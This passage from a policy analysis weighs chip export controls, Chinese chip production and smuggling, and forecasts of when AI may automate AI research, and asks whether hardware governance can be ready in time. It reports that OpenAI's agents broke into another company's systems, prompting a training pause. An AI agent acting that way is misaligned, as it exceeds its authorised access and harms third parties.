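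Governments could impose a mechanism at any of these stages. The United States could order American designers to include it, Taiwan could forbid TSMC to manufacture designs without it, and South Korea could stop memory sales to companies that refused. To keep making leading chips without the mechanism, a company would have to replace every supplier that had turned it away. American export policy already relies on the same idea. According to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, the policy's central assumption is that American dominance in a few specialised technologies creates "chokepoints" that the US government can exploit.

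The other producing countries would have to cooperate. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that they take part in today's export controls because they are US allies and share American worries about China. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would limit access to advanced chips for countries that don't regulate frontier AI. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip closely related to the H100, to approved Chinese customers. Five months earlier, Belfield had thought the controls had enough support in both American parties to continue for the foreseeable future.

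A rule would have to cover designers other than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s between July and September 2026. Google and Broadcom are also American, so a second large designer hardly weakens the US government's position, though a large Chinese manufacturer would weaken it a great deal.

### What Chinese factories produce

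Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and SMIC is the leading Chinese manufacturer. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Epoch AI, updated in September 2026) compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's. The last row assumes that Huawei can use only Chinese-made HBM.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
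| Computing power in H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Computing power in H100-equivalents, 2028 | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |

In 2026, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. A Hudson Institute paper, whose author supports export controls, cites IFP's estimate of 1% to 2%, which compares Huawei with the United States as a whole.

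Epoch AI reached its figure for 2026 by estimating how many chips each source of memory could support. About 750,000 chips use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Another 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025, 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026. The total matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. The smuggled part is the least certain. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in two memory distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative.

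Memory has been the main limit on Chinese AI chip production since about 2025. That year, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity to make millions of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and forecast that SMIC's advanced production would grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month to 80,000 in 2027. The Decoder reports that Huawei had also got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million logic dies made by TSMC. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, after which output will depend on smuggling and on how fast the Chinese memory maker CXMT can expand.

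SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year in an optimistic scenario for 2030. Even that would be only about a seventh of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

The absolute numbers matter more for a halt than these percentages. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are each about half as fast as an H100, so together they match about 120,000 H100s. A frontier training run may need 100,000. China can therefore already make enough chips for one such run each year with its own memory, though other customers want the same chips. By 2028, it could make enough for about ten runs a year.

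### Lithography and the way around it

The United States and its allies don't let China buy EUV machines, so SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure slows production and adds a chance of error. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for a similar TSMC process.

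Epoch AI thinks Chinese versions of the advanced chipmaking machines are unlikely before 2030. Until then, it expects SMIC to get no further than a process comparable to TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, with about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC's best. Most of the long-term outlook depends on this forecast, which is one of the hardest to check because China has strong reasons to keep its progress secret.

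Huawei hopes to manage without EUV by stacking two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It plans to use this in AI chips from 2030 and to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. Stacking is much harder for AI chips than for the phone chips Huawei is practising on, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of phone-sized pieces work, the same rate of defects leaves only 12% of the largest AI-sized pieces working. Both layers must work, so about half of the stacked phone chips would be usable but only about 1% of the stacked AI chips. Testing each layer before joining them would avoid much of this loss, but the joining is difficult. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028, two years before Huawei does so in AI chips, and with a better process.

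### From "generations behind" to near parity

Ansari's sources disagree widely about how far behind China is. One calls Chinese manufacturing "generations behind" in fields such as EUV lithography, while another describes Chinese chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei manager claimed in 2025 that Chinese companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. Huawei wants customers to believe this, but the other two judgements can both be defended, because one compares manufacturing and the other compares the chips themselves.

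| What is compared | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lithography | No advanced machines of its own expected before 2030 |
| One chip | Half the speed of an H100, a seventh of Nvidia's B300; three to four years behind |
| Chips in one fast network | Up to 8,192, compared with 72 for Nvidia |
| Yearly output of computing power | Less than 4% of Nvidia's |
| AI models | Competitive within months of leading American releases |

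The network row is the strongest argument for near parity, since many slow chips can replace a few fast ones if they exchange data quickly enough. However, Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well its largest systems do this. Its software is also immature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers helping on site, but had to go back to Nvidia. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

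The second and fourth rows are the relevant ones for American location checks against smuggling. People will pay smugglers for Nvidia's chips as long as those chips are several years ahead and Chinese ones are scarce, and Epoch AI's forecast implies that this will last until at least 2030. The key question for a halt is whether China can train a frontier model without any foreign chips. China is close to doing so if Meituan's claim is true.

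### Where the chips are

Nobody has a complete register of AI chips, so researchers estimate their location from customs records and their ownership from sales. According to the customs estimate summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips China made itself), and about 18% in the rest of the world.

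Epoch AI estimates from company reports and other disclosures that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The similarity between 71% and 72% is a coincidence, since American companies also build data centres abroad. Errors of several percent are normal in such work. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had overcounted by about a million H100-equivalents, around 5% of its total, because it hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's chips from a residual category.

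Barnett writes that relatively few large data centres contain the vast majority of this computing power and that ownership is becoming more concentrated, which makes reporting rules and inspections easier. But he expects the absolute number of chips outside these data centres to grow even if their share doesn't.

China is harder to observe. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Satellite images help with the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, based on its visible cooling equipment, company statements and the chips available at the time. That is only 7% of the largest American site's computing power, but close to the 100,000 mentioned above.

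ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total computing power at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling reports and computing power rented from Western cloud companies. A colleague estimated how much computing Chinese AI companies must need and got 2.8 million. They hadn't shown each other their results, which makes the agreement more impressive, but as the second ChinaTalk article notes, two wrong estimates can also coincide.

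Smaller countries are importing more chips, though it's often unclear whether the chips stay there. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, 32% more than in all of 2024, according to Notebookcheck. Some went into real data centres. The Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, also describes joint ventures and shared clouds in Malaysia that could let Chinese companies use chips they can't import. A location check would show such chips where their owner said they were, even while someone in another country used them. The American government moved on 16 November 2026 to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to offer Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

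The spread to other countries looks gradual so far. The Europe 2031 forecast, which builds on Dean's work, puts China at about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2031, Europe at 5% and all other countries except the United States at 11%. These shares are in gigawatts, which makes China's larger than it would be if measured in operations, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. If the forecast is right, the United States will still have authority over most of the world's AI data centres in 2031, but other countries will have several times as many chips as today.

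### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, about a third of China's total. The lower end is fairly well supported, since indictments and press investigations provide evidence of nearly 300,000. The range is wide because the rest is an estimate of what investigators missed.

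These numbers also help to check the others. Epoch AI says that 300,000 would be about a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself, so that amount is about 1.2 million. Adding 660,000 gives almost 1.9 million. If the million that Epoch AI removed from its ownership data was 5% of the total, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, and China had roughly 9% of them. This is close to the 10% from customs records, although the two estimates cover somewhat different periods. Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5% left out smuggled chips, which explains most of the difference.

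China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling, though countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

Belfield reported in 2025 that most assessments considered diversion small and insignificant. That June, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concluded instead that smuggling had probably undermined American policy significantly. The newer estimates support CNAS, since even the low end would be enough chips for almost three frontier clusters. They also indicate roughly how much location checks could have achieved if Nvidia had built them in from the start.

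### Licensed sales in 2026

Legal sales were supposed to become China's main source of advanced chips in 2026. In January, the US Commerce Department began considering export applications for the H200 case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. For example, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and sales to China couldn't exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers.

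RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that production restarted in March, when Nvidia's chief executive said both governments had given their approval. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the companies held back after guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to use Chinese chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through American territory.

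Sales of these chips to China finally appeared in Nvidia's accounts for the quarter that ended on 25 October. They came to $2.4 billion, including other chips of the same generation. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, gives Nvidia's total data-centre revenue for the quarter as $107.6 billion, so China's share was about 2%, when it had once been at least a fifth. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping these chips to China and gave no reason.

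About 600,000 H200s were meanwhile waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Reuters reporting cited by Financial Express. Most of them can't have been part of that quarter's $2.4 billion in sales, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 is only $4,000 per chip, far below any plausible price. The H200 performs as many operations per second as the H100, so if Beijing let the waiting chips in, they would add about two thirds as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output.

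### Do export controls lengthen the window?

Supporters say the controls stop China at the stages it can't replace. Epoch AI agrees that restricting memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, and that restricting lithography limits how fast each chip can be. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says it is virtually impossible for Huawei to close the gap and warns more about relaxing the controls. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

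Opponents say that the controls create the rival industry they are meant to prevent. Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and the faults they report help Huawei improve its software. Epoch AI describes this effect but thinks it's still at an early stage. Equipment purchases provide more concrete evidence. The controls don't cover most tools for joining stacked chips, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings essay arguing that scarcity may also have taught Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. If so, the controls have sped up the algorithmic progress that weakens training thresholds everywhere.

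A game-theoretic model published in 2026 by Jiho Yoon and colleagues allows for both effects. As Ansari summarises it, very strict controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while very lenient ones let evasion continue. The most effective controls fall between these extremes, with carefully chosen enforcement and compliance costs that companies can bear. This result depends on the rival investing more when controls get stricter, and on that investment producing usable technology. Chinese companies have clearly invested more as controls tightened, but the results vary by component. The extra money has expanded memory production quickly but hasn't yet produced an EUV machine.

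A simple calculation, separate from Yoon's model, shows how strong the second effect would have to be for controls to backfire. If the leader makes *G* times as much as the rival, and this ratio shrinks by a factor of *r* each year, the rival catches up after ln(*G*) / ln(*r*) years. Suppose that without controls the ratio would start at 10 and shrink 1.3-fold a year. The rival would then catch up in 8.8 years. If controls raise the starting ratio to 100, the rival would catch up sooner than that only if the ratio shrank more than 1.69-fold a year (1.3 squared), because ln(100) is twice ln(10).

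Epoch AI expects the ratio between Nvidia's output and what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM to fall from about 200 in 2026 to 100 in 2028, or by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, Huawei would need another 13 years to catch up. In this example, the controls would have lengthened the window by more than four years. This estimate is very uncertain, because CXMT may expand faster after 2028 and because nobody can observe how fast China would have caught up without controls. If the ratio would have fallen by a factor of 1.1 a year without controls, instead of 1.3, catching up would have taken 24 years, and the controls would have shortened the window.

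The H200 episode is the closest thing to a test. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials approved the sales partly to slow China's push for independence. Beijing responded by restricting imports to protect its own chipmakers. This suggests that by 2026, relaxing the controls no longer did much to slow Chinese production. The controls may still have done harm by making Beijing so determined.

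Controls also reduce the influence they rely on. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found that earlier controls led American and Chinese supply chains to separate broadly. Once Chinese companies stop buying American chips, Washington can't attach conditions to the sales.

### Rules imposed on China and rules agreed with it

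Ansari's deadline, the spread of chip manufacturing, applies to rules that the United States and its allies impose on everyone else. Chips made in Chinese factories lack the American mechanism, and neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands can add it. It may already be too late to impose a halt this way, given how many chips China has and can make.

An agreement that includes China doesn't depend on who makes the chips, provided China opens its factories to inspectors as other producers would. Inspectors would add SMIC's and CXMT's plants to their list of sites, which would still be short because advanced chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes. Many Chinese companies design AI chips, including Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, but they compete for the same few sources of advanced memory. Huawei is also building its own factories, so the number of sites will grow.

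Chinese production might make an agreement easier to accept. A country that relied entirely on American chips would have to trust that Washington hadn't hidden a switch in them, and Beijing's reported suspicion of the H200 shows how little it trusts Washington on this. If China made its own chips, it could propose its own version of the mechanism and let American experts examine it while Chinese experts examined the American one. Each side would then have to check two designs instead of one.

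Waiting also makes an agreement harder to carry out, because inspectors would have to find more chips that had already left the factory. If inspections began in early 2029, Huawei would probably have made a few million H100-equivalents since the start of 2026. If they began two years later, inspectors would also have to account for the chips it made in 2029 and 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, 2030 alone would add 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents.

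## Forecasts of when dangerous capabilities arrive

Many people who give a deadline for hardware governance base it on forecasts of AI progress. A regime meant to prevent a dangerous model has to work before anyone trains one, because nobody could prove afterwards that the developer had deleted every copy.

This deadline applies mainly to a halt and to treaties with the same aim. Smuggling checks and reporting rules would still be useful once such a model existed, but a government that wanted advance warning of the model would need the reporting rules in place beforehand.

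### Which capability sets the deadline

The capabilities usually considered dangerous are severe cyber capability, help with biological weapons, and the automation of AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's safety framework. AI agents had already caused several well-known hacking incidents that year, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes. It is too late for a halt meant to come before that capability. There may still be time for one before AI can help develop novel biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

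Barnett wants governments to be ready before AI can automate AI research. He thinks companies may be especially keen to build a model that can do this, because its danger is less obvious than the danger of a model that can design a weapon.

Automation is gradual, so forecasters have to say how much of it they mean. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses these definitions:

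- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

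Anthropic's own safety policy sets a lower threshold. It is crossed if capabilities are improving twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. She works at METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had crossed a separate early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

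People who agree about how fast AI is improving can therefore disagree about whether the deadline has passed or is still some years away, because they choose different milestones.

### The forecasts of April and August 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the AI Futures Project's best-known work, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its writers considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they put the probability at 50%, were somewhat later.

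In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both relied mostly on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. They had thought it was doubling every 5.5 months, but revised that to every 4 to 4.5 months after seeing how new models performed.

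Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years to one at an 80% success rate. A threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone brought his forecast date forward by about six months.

By August, the group was less happy with time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is *u* today, an automated coder needs an uplift of *U*, and uplift minus one doubles every *d* months, the wait is

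*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5. With these values, uplift minus one must grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings of 5 months each, or 21 months. The next table shows the results for other values of *u* and *d*.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
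| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

All of these inputs have some support. The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The two low values for uplift come from a METR study that probably underestimated it, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Even if growth is exponential, the defensible answers are about two and a half years apart.

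The group's other new method extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement was weak evidence, since the same people chose the inputs for each method. Brendan Halstead, another member, thought their combined model was overconfident. He gave an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, so even in this group, one forecaster saw a 20% chance that it would take more than eight years.

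### The November revision

METR then published evidence from inside Anthropic, a leading developer, where its researchers worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing staff and examining data on test scores, computation and unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of many tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which amounts to about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

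According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one arriving before 2029. The group also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In their August model, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4%.

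They checked the new date in several ways. Extrapolating "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speed-up that Anthropic's employees report gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their August model that matched the 1.7-fold estimate gave a median of February 2027. Runs that also matched a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave later dates, because the speed-up started from a higher point and so was growing more slowly.

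Cotra explains that if AI capabilities improve twice as fast while computation contributes the same amount each year, researchers must be improving their methods more than twice as fast. Suppose methods used to contribute *s* a year and computation *c*. Doubled progress is 2*s* + 2*c*, so methods must now contribute 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times as much as before. If computation used to contribute 50% to 100% as much as methods, methods are now improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

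Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important, so the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's estimate, she starts from a two- to threefold speed-up in methods, which requires a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. She raises the labour figure to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find. If such gains keep compounding, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

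Anthropic employees reported a similar figure, about 12-fold, in informal Slack polls, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

### How far to trust it

The November forecasts rest heavily on one company and one report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees with many of the conclusions and says that publishing the details would have helped other developers go faster. That may be true, but outsiders still can't check the most important inference, that AI caused the faster pace.

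Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. The index also favours tasks that are easy to mark, so it may exaggerate real gains. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that finding.

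Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes the most direct case against forecasts that dangerous capabilities will arrive soon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares these forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Real tasks are messier than test questions, and the ones that models can complete are much shorter. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

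Naam's evidence concerns actual research, which is what matters for automation, but he uses little or no data from Anthropic. Both findings could be true if AI speeds up a company's research by doing many short tasks under supervision. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI this way. Neither source shows whether supervised help leads quickly to AI that needs no supervision.

*Quickly, There’s No Time*, a November post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, takes a middle position. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

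### Why forecasts differ by decades

Other forecasts cover a much wider range. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies also use targets to motivate staff and investors, so this one shouldn't count as a neutral estimate.

In July 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website that collects many people's predictions, was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the forecasts of an expert panel and of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The experts put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

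| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 (Halstead) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a target |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
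| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Differing definitions explain only part of the spread. An automated coder could exist years before an AI that also outperforms most lawyers and accountants. But top-expert-dominating AI is at least as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI, and the AI Futures Project gives it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The institute's experts give AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, if they put its chance this century at 80% and expect half of that chance to fall by 2050.

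The forecasts also make different assumptions. The AI Futures Project asks what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. A forecaster who expects laws, wars or financial crises to slow development should give a later date, even if they have the same view of the technology. The institute also surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's report.

Forecasters probably disagree most about feedback, meaning whether AI that speeds up AI research keeps speeding it up further. Suppose one forecaster thinks a milestone is 10 years away at the old pace of progress, and another thinks it is 40. The table shows how long each would wait under three assumptions.

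| Pace of progress | 10 years of old progress | 40 years of old progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old rate | 10 years | 40 years |
| Stays at twice the old rate | 5 years | 20 years |
| Starts at twice the old rate and doubles every year | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |

Two people who disagree by 30 years about the distance end up less than two years apart on the date if feedback is strong, but stay decades apart without it. The measurements at Anthropic support at least the second row for that company, but a single year of faster progress can't establish the third. Mowshowitz similarly argues that small changes in acceleration can dramatically change when things happen.

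### The chance that a regime is ready in time

To decide whether to start, a government needs to compare how long the regime will take to put in place with how long the dangerous capability will take to arrive. Both are uncertain, but it can compare them using probabilities, without knowing the arrival date. In a purely illustrative example, the regime takes 3, 6 or 9 years, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the capability arrives in 2, 5 or 10 years, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. If the two times are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the chance of each combination.

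| | Arrival in 2 years (20%) | Arrival in 5 years (30%) | Arrival in 10 years (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time 3 years (25%) | Too late | Ready, 7.5% | Ready, 12.5% |
| Lead time 6 years (50%) | Too late | Too late | Ready, 25% |
| Lead time 9 years (25%) | Too late | Too late | Ready, 12.5% |

The governance regime has a 57.5% chance of being ready before dangerous capabilities arrive. Comparing only the averages would make the odds look better, since the average lead time for the regime is six years and the capabilities arrive after 6.9 years on average.

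If the government starts two years later, the regime will be in place 5, 8 or 11 years from today. It then reliably precedes the capability only if the capability takes 10 years and the lead time is one of the two shorter ones. The probability of this is 37.5%, or 45% if a tie at five years counts as a success. A two-year delay therefore lowers the probability of success by up to 20 percentage points, although in most combinations it doesn't change the outcome.

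The result depends heavily on whose forecast is used. One way to represent the November view is to assign a 60% chance to the capability arriving within a year and keep the other dates in the same proportions, at 15% for five years and 25% for ten. The regime is then ready first only 29% of the time. If the capability is certainly more than ten years away, as many of the institute's experts presumably believe, the regime is always ready first.

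Engineering time still matters, because some measures could be in place much sooner than new chips. Inspections and a chip registry could start in under a year if governments admitted inspectors, which is before all three of the original arrival dates. Under the November forecasts, these and firmware updates are nearly the only tools that could be in place before a superhuman AI researcher arrives.

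### Governing after the milestone

All of these calculations assume that the window closes when the capability arrives. It might stay open longer if governments could monitor how people used the model. Barnett mentions detecting forbidden work, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, and checking that chips run only approved models. If either method kept a late regime useful for two years after the capability arrived, the chance of success in the original example would rise from 57.5% to 77.5%.

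This is most plausible for automated AI research, which would still require large data centres that inspectors could monitor. It is much less plausible for a model if a single copy of it could help somebody design a pathogen.

Two years may also be optimistic. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months, so governments might soon have to monitor a second country's models. In November, Lifland and colleagues added that China would probably be able to steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps its weights. If the model can do research unsupervised, its developer could make progress that would ordinarily take several years while inspectors were negotiating access. Monitoring how models are used probably extends the window by only months, unless the developer and its closest rivals cooperate.

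### Faster engineering, faster AI

If AI sped up work on the mechanisms enough to cut the example's three lead times by a third, to 2, 4 and 6 years, the regime would have a 72.5% chance of being ready first.

But if AI sped up developers' work by the same factor, all the arrival and lead times in the example would shrink by that factor, and the probability would remain 57.5%. The effect on the probability therefore depends on which kind of work speeds up more. The gains measured so far are at an AI developer, on well-specified tasks. If AI halved the arrival times but shortened the lead times by only a third, the probability would fall to 45%.

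A government could shift this balance by giving engineers who work on verification early access to the best models and enough computation to use them. Developers now keep both mostly for their own research.

### Slowing down to gain time

Developers can change when dangerous capabilities arrive. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after another incident. Both pauses were short and responded to specific security failures. By late November, OpenAI had released the new models Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

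In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry slow down to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the proposal, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

In the original example, two extra years from a slowdown by developers would raise the chance of being ready from 57.5% to 77.5%, as much as a window that stayed open two years longer. One extra year would produce several ties between lead time and arrival, so the result would depend on how one counted them. If governments responded to the two-year slowdown by starting two years later, the chance would return to 57.5%.

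A slowdown in AI training wouldn't stop chip production. At the current growth rate, inspectors would have to account for almost seven times as much computing power after two years, unless the same agreement also covered production or required governance mechanisms in new chips.

Companies seem unlikely to slow down for that long. METR's researchers were inside Anthropic when Amodei published his essay, and they measured the company moving about twice as fast as before. This doesn't show bad faith, because he was asking for collective action, and a company that slowed down alone would lose its lead. But estimates of the time remaining should not include the extra years until measurements show a slowdown.

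AI progress is difficult to measure. In November, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predicted text after pre-training and proposed that the industry use such figures to set its pace. These figures would be hard to compare between companies that train on different data, and they would miss improvements from later stages of training, which have recently mattered a great deal. Anthropic's promise to permanently admit outside evaluators could fill part of that gap if the evaluators are allowed to publish enough for rivals to believe them.

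### What the forecasts can support

Forecasters who follow the subject closely have recently made large errors in both directions. *AI 2027* expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and as far as its writers can tell, this hasn't happened. They judged in August that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, but in November that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recalls that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

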